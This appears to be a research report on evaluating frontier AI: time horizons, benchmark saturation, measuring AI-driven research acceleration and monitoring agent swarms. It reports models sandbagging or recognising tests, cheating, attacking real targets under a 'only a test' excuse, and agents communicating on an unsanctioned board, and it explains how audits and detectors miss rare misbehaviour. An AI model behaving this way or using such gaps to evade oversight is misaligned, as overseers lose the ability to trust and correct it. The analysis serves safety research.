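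If that pace continues, the horizon will grow from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month in a little over seven months. Kwa and colleagues timed more than 800 human attempts in 2,529 hours, which would be enough for only 15 attempts at month-long tasks. Evaluators will probably have to rely more on estimated times, as METR already did for most of its long tasks in January.

Automatic scoring favours work with a checkable answer, however long the task. The update therefore includes tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in coding, the maintainers of software projects would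 reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, according to METR's *Notes*. Infobae notes that the capabilities index behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is also biased towards easily checked tasks.

The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. The shorter horizons fit what METR found on judgment tasks and code changes. The growing gap is less certain, because Naam's comparison for OpenAI covers only June to October, and staff may give a better model harder work, which would lower its measured success. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidy ones, though their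 data end in early 2025.

### The same model with different software

The largest recent example of elicitation's effect is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. On September 3, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness (another word for scaffold), which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% on a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

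The model's weights were presumably the same in both cases, so neither number depends on the model alone. The foundation uses the lower one to compare companies, which makes sense because every model gets the same help. The higher one is more useful for judging what GPT-6 Astra can do for a customer or an attacker. An outsider who had only the standard result would have thought the environments were still hard for AI.

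The harness doesn't always matter this much. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran three models on its new test suite in both the old and new systems, and their time horizons barely changed. On the older suite, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Testers can't know in advance how much the harness will matter, and the developer, who trained the model and built tools for it, usually has the best guess. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its own coding harness. Without such help, outside evaluators are more likely than the company's staff to underestimate a new model.

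### How quickly hard benchmarks filled up

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, saturated 14 months after its launch, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

| Test | Early best result | Later result | Time between |
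|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness for the later result | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Under 6 months |
| METR's time-horizon suite 1.1 | 5 hours 20 minutes (January 2026) | At least 16 hours (May 2026) | Just over 3 months |

These speeds are only roughly comparable. Epoch corrected FrontierMath between the two results, after finding errors that affected 42% of its problems, so faulty problems may have lowered the early score. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated on the other harness but not on the standard one. Still, all three tests lost much of their value sooner than people would have expected from METR's seven-month doubling time.

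Two models that both score 100% on a saturated test may differ enormously in ability. This is a particular problem during a takeoff, when observers most need to measure the difference between successive models. They can write harder tests, but they also need to run them on older models to see how much has changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for version 1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

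### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Yampolskiy quotes a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only when someone was monitoring them. A model might similarly hide a dangerous skill if showing it would lead the developer to restrict or retrain the model.

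Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but finding none proves little. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model mentioned such suspicions less than Opus 4.5 did. The card adds that this improvement is hard to interpret, because further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. A low rate of such remarks can mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model has stopped mentioning its suspicions. A comment on Igor Ivanov's forum page reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly test Opus 4.6.

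Another approach is to find out how models recognise tests. In work that METR published on November 16, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. This is worrying even if a model can't tell tests from real work, because it could try its hardest on coding problems and behave well only when it recognises an alignment test.

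To look for sandbagging, researchers can briefly train a model on correct solutions and check whether its score rises more than that little training should explain. When they trained models to underperform on purpose, this method recovered most of the hidden ability, but not if the model could recognise that it was in training. Researchers also test their detectors on known cases. METR's *Featured Research* describes MALT, a dataset of behaviours that undermine evaluations, including sandbagging. Some of these behaviours arose naturally and others were prompted. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it.

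An essay on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, argues that current checks give less assurance than developers claim. In auditing games, auditors have often found the flaw planted in a model, but it is unclear how well they would find flaws that nobody planted, and in one recent game they missed the planted one. The essay also warns against relying on many weak tests added together. If five independent tests each had an 80% chance of exposing a hidden skill, the chance that all five would miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the model recognises all five as tests for the same reason, that chance is still 20%.

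These checks can rule out crude sandbagging, where the model's output reveals what it is doing or a little extra training brings out the hidden ability. They could still miss a model that recognises tests without revealing it and consistently underperforms. Evaluation awareness casts much more doubt on claims that a model is safe because it lacks some ability than on claims that it has the ability. This is because a model can deliberately fail to break into a network but can't fake a successful break-in if the testers check for cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that, at least on those tasks, it was trying to score as high as it could.

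Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to evade detection. That concern is reasonable, but it means no test result would clearly be good news for the developer. METR says evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems, because tests before release cannot settle whether a model behaves well or has learned to hide its problems.

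Models also mistake reality for a test. AISI studied why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real targets in the August incident. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the attack rate did not fall. The model often justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, and it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. This suggests that "it's only a test" was at least partly an excuse for what the model was going to do anyway. Evaluators who find such a remark in a transcript therefore can't assume that the model would have behaved differently if it had believed the target was real.

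### Can anyone foresee new capabilities?

Yampolskiy thinks better tests won't solve the underlying problem. He gives more than a dozen reasons why nobody can reliably foresee all the capabilities of an advanced system, and they vary a lot in strength.

One of the better reasons to doubt the tests is that nobody can test for a skill they haven't thought of. Critics of the idea that AI skills emerge suddenly point out that weaker forms of these skills already existed in smaller models. Yampolskiy replies that this doesn't help with skills that no one tested for. For example, on AISI's Zero Energy test network, the models devised new attack techniques and built their own tools. AISI said that none of its earlier test networks had produced this kind of behaviour. Someone who had only the earlier results could have predicted that the next models would be better at hacking, but probably not how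 they would go about it.

Yampolskiy also writes that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition". This is true if "emergent" means "unpredictable", but that definition doesn't tell us which capabilities are emergent. Many can be predicted, at least in broad outline. For several years, METR's trend predicted fairly well how long a task the next models could do, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict specific capabilities.

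Computational irreducibility is the idea that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them step by step. If AI models are like this, nobody can work out their abilities from theory alone, but developers can still test a model by running it in a closed environment before they release it. His comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is weaker still. He says one has to stop a system from learning in order to assess its state, but this is no great obstacle for current models because a developer can copy the weights and test the copy. It would matter more for a system that kept learning in use, since the copy would soon be out of date.

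Therefore, no finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability. The same is true of people and most complicated software. Yampolskiy lists measures that are still possible, including keeping full logs, searching for new capabilities with automated tools, and using AI systems to monitor each other.

His most practical argument is that if companies train models faster, thorough testing may take longer than training. A time-horizon evaluation already takes METR at least one to two weeks, including repairs to broken tasks and human review of suspicious runs. Longer tasks will add to this, and faster progress leaves less time before the next model arrives. METR says its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases. In the summer of 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

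## Can outsiders tell how fast AI is speeding up AI research?

METR needs at least a week to measure a new model's time horizon, so the faster AI improves, the sooner each result is out of date. Future progress also depends on what is causing the current pace. A company that progresses faster because it buys more chips will slow down when money or electricity runs short. If its models are doing the research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart from test scores alone, and most of the other evidence is inside the companies.

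People often confuse automation and acceleration with uplift, the factor by which AI increases a researcher's output. A company could automate most of its coding while its researchers get only a little more done, and its research could fail to accelerate at all because experiments are waiting for available chips.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined their argument and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how much this would speed up research. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, some observers take the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others regard it as a mundane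 extension of existing software.

### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures in March 2026. Four concern misbehaviour by AI and whether people would catch its mistakes. The other ten, shown below, concern how much of the research AI does or how fast the research moves.

| Measure | What it captures | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Anyone who can test the model | Real research is messier, and answers may have leaked into the training data |
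| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Whoever runs the trial | The outcome depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | How fast methods improve | Companies, with rough outside estimates | Better data or larger training runs may explain the gain |
| Staff surveys | How much AI seems to help | Companies | People misjudge their own productivity |
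| AI's part in major decisions | How far staff rely on AI's judgment | Companies | Staff may play down AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to supervising AI | Companies | A change of priorities can have the same effect |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Whether a company needs fewer people | Companies, and partly LinkedIn | Human work may become more valuable until automation is complete |
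| Computing power by use | Growth in the company's own use of agents | Companies, with rough outside estimates | Efficiency gains and customer demand also change the split |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | A shift from wages to machines | Companies | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| What AI may do without approval | How much freedom AI has | Companies | Staff may approve requests without reading them |

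Companies hold most of this data, and they have the least reason to share the more informative parts. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as easy to run and not very sensitive, because the answers are subjective and competitors would learn little from them. They rate data on how a company divides its computing power as highly sensitive, because it reveals the company's resources and priorities. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing even the computing power used for their main training runs. A company might also understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and outsiders would find this hard to check.

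The measures are more useful together. If a company's agents use twice as much computing power as last year, the company may have grown. If customers' use grew by only 50% over the same period, it is more likely that the company has handed more of its own work to AI. But most of the measures reflect automation that has already happened, so a regulator who waited for them to look alarming might have little time left to act.

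### What companies publish

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code (code accepted into its shared codebase) that Claude writes. A line of routine testing code counts the same as a line that changes how a model learns. The share was already over 80% in May 2026 and can't exceed 100%, so it will soon stop changing even if Claude takes on much more work.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader figure, its R&D Automation Index, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. If the models made the same mistakes in both months, the rise is probably real even if the 26% is wrong.

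In a post that thezvi quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining three quarters of the work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter. It may be harder, because companies usually automate the easiest work first.

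OpenAI's main claim, made in *Research acceleration* on September 6, 2026, is that by its own measurements it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A system that often needs help can still be very useful, but outsiders can't tell from this claim about capability how much time OpenAI's researchers save or how much faster its models improve.

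### Why more output need not mean more speed

Suppose that a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and that the rest of the job doesn't change. Computer scientists know the result as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of the work is coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78

times as fast. The other half of the work now takes up 89% of the time, so better coding tools add little. At 16 times the old coding speed, the speed-up is 1.88, and even instant coding would only double the speed of the whole.

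The same formula gives a rough idea of what an automation figure could mean. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be 1.35 times as fast. At 90% the factor would be 10, and at 99% it would be 100, so going from 90% to 99% would matter far more than reaching 90% in the first place. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that a company could automate nearly everything and still have to wait for people to do one remaining task, such as choosing the direction of research. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the measures.

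Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, drew a bolder conclusion from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried several economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

This seems to conflict with the factor of 1.78, but the two calculations use different eights. Amdahl's law started from coding that was eight times as fast. If research always needed code and other work in the same proportions, the amount of code would also have grown by only 1.78 times. Kwa started from eight times as much code. To produce that much, researchers must have changed how they work, for example by writing programs for analyses they used to do by hand. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a Cobb-Douglas function:

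research output = (code)ᵃ × (other work)¹⁻ᵃ

Eight times as much code and the same amount of other work give 2.83 times the output if a = 0.5 (8^0.5), and twice the output if a = 1/3. The uplift therefore depends on how much coding contributes to research, which nobody outside the company can measure well.

Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as a line written before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the uplift in the example falls from 2.83 to 2. The code's quality is also doubtful, since project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass automatic tests. Before agents existed, researchers presumably wrote the most valuable code first, so the additional code is probably worth less. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with him, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other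 person had.

Outsiders could not work out how much AI research is speeding up from a correct estimate of uplift alone. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues cite work arguing that thinking and computing power complement each other in frontier experiments. If that is right, a company that doubles its researchers' output without adding chips will make less than twice as much progress.

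### How well people judge their own speed

An easier way to estimate uplift is to ask people how much AI helps them. METR's randomized trial from early 2025 is the best-known reason to be careful with their answers (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract). Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

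The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal pace when they were working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. This shows that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. The trial is no evidence of how useful current agents are, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date.

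In February, METR (2026) reported trouble repeating the trial with better tools because developers had become unwilling to give up AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will underestimate the speed-up. The most reliable way to measure uplift has therefore become harder to use as the tools have improved, and METR decided to change the trial's design.

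In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate for the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on the question. The two can differ because people may spend the time they save on less important tasks. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

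METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR suspects they had the earlier trial in mind. Their estimates may have been more accurate than those of other groups, or they may have overcorrected.

At Anthropic, the self-reported gains grew much faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says that in February 2026, researchers there reported that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity at the median. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean of the reported gains was fourfold. The Indian Express reports that METR later collected figures from informal Slack polls and interviews. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

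Todd was sceptical of the size of these gains, partly because of METR's trial. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor as the developers in 2025, their uplift would still be eightfold. But there is no reason to expect the same error from different people using different tools, and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer a Slack poll. The trend is more believable than the numbers, since a steady tendency to exaggerate would raise every answer but wouldn't make the answers grow over time.

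Researchers gave more modest answers when asked whether AI could replace people. Of 18 Anthropic researchers in a survey Todd describes, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the researchers.

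### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest that outsiders have come to measuring acceleration directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff examined internal data that covered about half of the measures in the table above. According to thezvi's long extracts from the report, the data included:

- scores for unreleased models on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, with sample tasks and what the agents had spent on them
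- historical figures on how efficiently the company trained and ran its models
- the computing power it had used for training in each area
- headcounts, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances
- code volumes, staff surveys and spending on AI agents
- documents on research that AI had done by itself, and forecasts for a future model.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. It worked most closely with two researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring acceleration. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases refused to provide relevant data.

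METR's factor of 1.9 compares the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their earlier growth. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, this means Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in a year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025. Overall, METR thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 because the interval leaves out some uncertainty, such as whether AECI measures the right thing. METR's judgment also applies only to well-specified tasks.

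METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report. Most of the project's staff came to believe in the acceleration anyway, though some disagreement remained. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. People are less likely to read a result into ambiguous data when they expected the opposite.

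Anthropic supplied the data, and its incentives were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its models were improving faster. But during METR's investigation its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress, and a finding of rapid acceleration could invite regulation. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to exaggerate its speed.

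METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Steady growth in Anthropic's compute had already contributed to the old pace, so compute could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up, and METR found that any such speedup was not responsible.

It was harder to tell how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of it by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If "most" means more than half of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress more than 1.45 times as fast. Staff said that AI mainly helped human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that those would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, emphasized METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions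 to model training on its own.

This is much less than one would expect if researchers were 12 times as productive. The figures differ partly because the factor of 12 is for the newest internal model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year. Staff probably also exaggerate, and a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments. An outsider cannot calculate either figure from the other.

METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress from speeding up further in the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of significant ones. But its understanding changed several times as it got more detailed information, so it was not confident in this conclusion. Failing to find a bottleneck in 11 weeks is also fairly weak evidence that none exists, especially when the company's own researchers are uncertain.

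The report gives reasons why the estimate could be too low or too high. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR might also have overestimated the acceleration, because AECI favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The factor compares Anthropic only with its own past, so a recovery from a slow period will look like acceleration even if the company is only catching up with its competitors.

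### Why public scores looked steady

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures. But Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models first appeared in 2024, so this acceleration began long before the one METR was studying.

Anthropic's public models provided mixed evidence of a newer acceleration. The company fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6 and found growth of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about 1 point above the line. An outsider could easily see this as a single jump followed by a return to the earlier trend.

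The table shows why the public couldn't tell a single jump from a lasting acceleration. It gives the total gain in two hypothetical cases, both taking 13.6 points a year as the old pace. In the first, Anthropic made a single jump of 5.8 points when Mythos Preview arrived. In the second, it progressed 1.9 times as fast from the beginning of October 2025.

| | After 5 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
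| One jump, then the old pace | 11.5 points | 19.4 points |
| 1.9 times the old pace throughout | 10.8 points | 25.8 points |

After five months, when Anthropic's staff had just received Mythos Preview, the two cases differ by less than a point. After a year they differ by more than 6 points, but by then only Anthropic had the newest models to compare. Opus 4.7 wasn't a good test because it scored below Mythos Preview and didn't show how far Anthropic's best work had advanced.

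Looking at the whole industry would not have helped much. An index of the best public model follows whichever company is ahead, so a company that starts from behind can improve twice as fast for months without raising the top score.

Before the estimates of 1.7 and 1.9, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5. All three figures rely largely on the same index and the same earlier models, so they don't independently confirm one another.

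### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for acceleration. As quoted by Chan and colleagues, the threshold is compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

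METR's factor of 1.9 is close to the doubling the policy requires, but it uses a different baseline. In its overall judgment, METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period, which includes the arrival of reasoning models. If progress was already faster then than in most of 2018–2024, a factor well below 2 on METR's baseline would cross the threshold. However, the policy refers to AI progress in general, while METR measured one company that may have had a slow start. Cotra's reading is plausible, but the published numbers don't show whether it is correct.

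In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risks from automated research were very low. After the November study, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

### What the public can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of what Anthropic removed was hard even to describe without revealing it.

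Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to draw an overall conclusion from it. Because of the redactions, readers can't weigh these interpretations themselves or compare the evidence with what they know from elsewhere. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, given how much is at stake.

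A reader who has to trust METR can at least check its record and interests. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. It also published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, such as its criticism of the August risk report. None of this shows its interpretation is right, and a second group with the same access might have reached a different one.

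McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that revealing what drove the speed-up could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method that a competitor could copy, but a weaker one for hiding aggregate figures, because a competitor can't build anything from a growth rate. According to KSL, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A more precise number might encourage others to race, but the published factor of about two already does that.

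There are also ways to check the evidence without publishing all of it. In October 2026, shortly before the study came out, METR published an article proposing broad questions about the acceleration of AI research that the public needs to understand to judge the risk of losing control of AI. Someone could answer many of these without revealing how a model was trained. Thezvi suggests that Congress ask for the full report and, as the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed, subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then have people who work for neither METR nor Anthropic examine METR's reasoning in private.

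## Why are large groups of AI agents hard to follow?

Anthropic's staff had evidence that METR's readers lacked. But when a company runs thousands of agents at once, even its own staff may not know what happened, despite having every record of what the agents did.

Large groups of AI agents are hard to follow for four main reasons. The agents write more than people can read. They work at the same time, so the order of events can be unclear. They influence each other, so a group can do things that no single transcript shows. And if they use other companies' services, no organisation has all the records. Solving one of these problems often doesn't help with the others. For example, reading logs faster doesn't give an observer access to logs that another company holds.

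Agents can leave more detailed records than human workers do, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that they work at a speed and scale that traditional monitoring can't handle.

### Too much to read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the attack on Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. One person reading a message a minute would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read 70,000 messages. Thirty people could split the messages and finish in a week, but none of them would have read the whole conversation.

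A company can save time by reading a random sample. Suppose that k transcripts contain something serious and that reviewers read a share f of all transcripts. They miss each bad transcript with probability 1 − f, so

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If they read 1% and there are ten bad transcripts, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

| Bad transcripts | Reviewers read 1% | Reviewers read 5% | Reviewers read 20% |
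|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Random audits are therefore good at finding common misbehaviour but often miss rare misbehaviour, even when it is serious. The table's figures are also calculated as if reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read.

Alternatively, software can scan every transcript and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose that a detector catches all ten bad transcripts in a million and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The number of false alarms is

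0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

so only about 1% of the alarms are real. The detector is still very useful. At ten minutes per transcript, people could check all 1,010 alarms in about 168 hours, whereas a million transcripts would take one person more than 80 years. But someone who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. The company can make the detector less sensitive, but then it will probably miss some of the ten. A second detector whose errors were independent of the first would cut the false alarms from 1,000 to about one. Independence is hard to achieve, though, if both detectors use similar AI models.

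Checking that takes a few weeks may also be too slow. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note that agents may take several consequential actions in rapid succession before a person notices. They therefore expect real-time monitoring to be mostly automatic. Because it has to work immediately, they think it is best suited to clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools.

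### Events without a clear order

Investigators who have read everything still need to work out which events came before which. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport explained why this can be impossible in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He considered several processes that run at once, have no shared clock and communicate only by messages. For these he defined a "happened before" relation, written a → b, with three rules:

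- If a and b are steps of the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the two events are concurrent, and the messages don't determine which came first. The relation is therefore only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of events unordered.

For example, suppose agent A rewrites a software test and then messages agent B about it. Agent B reports that its code passes the test and then receives the message. The rules show that the rewrite and B's report both came before B received the message, but not which of the two came first. An observer can't tell from this whether B's code passed the old test or the new one, unless B also recorded which version it ran.

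The number of possible histories grows very quickly with the number of agents. Two agents that each take ten steps without exchanging messages could have taken them in 184,756 different orders, and three such agents in about 5.6 trillion. Every message between agents rules out some of these orders.

A company can work out the order of most events by synchronising its computers' clocks and timestamping every log entry, but this doesn't work for events closer together than the clocks' error. Times from different companies' computers may match less well.

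Lamport's relation would be useful even with perfect clocks, because a → b means that a could have influenced b. Suppose two agents start doing the same strange thing a minute apart. If no chain of messages connects them, the later agent can't have copied the earlier one, and a common cause, such as their training, is more likely.

But this reasoning works only if the records include every channel of communication. Lamport gives the example of someone who enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the phone call. Agents can create the same gap by leaving notes for each other in a file that nobody thought of as a way to communicate.

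### Behaviour that no single transcript shows

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high. The report also lists seven factors that contribute to these failures. One is destabilising dynamics, in which agents' reactions to each other create feedback loops. Another is emergent agency, in which a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone.

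An observer who checks agents one at a time can miss the effects of many agents acting together. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that quickly moves data or money between organisations. One agent doing this may be harmless, but vast numbers doing it at once might crash servers or a stock market. A monitor would have to combine data from many agents, for example by checking whether their prices move together. Agents can also start other agents, and in 2024 there was no good way to detect this.

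Chan and colleagues mention the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 as an example of a destabilising feedback loop. It also shows how hard such an event can be to explain afterwards. Major US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

Exchanges had recorded the trades in great detail, but the two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), still took almost five months to publish their explanation. Their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, begins with one large trader's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second,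 bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

This back-and-forth increased the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. Someone who read only that program's log would have seen it sell 9% of the volume, as instructed. The futures stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

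Even this explanation was incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that he had contributed to the crash. The regulators' report had not mentioned him. How much he contributed is still disputed.

Investigators of AI agents have one advantage over the regulators, because agents often write down their reasons for acting, though those reasons may be inaccurate. But the selling program followed a rule that a person could state in one sentence, while a language model has no such rule and may act differently when someone reruns it in the same situation.

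### Records that belong to different organisations

Suppose a company uses an agent to book business trips. The firm that runs the agent can see all its inputs and outputs. The airline sees only the requests to its own website, and the bank sees only the payments. If the agent books the wrong flights for hundreds of people, investigators may need all three sets of records, and each organisation may have good reasons not to share its own.

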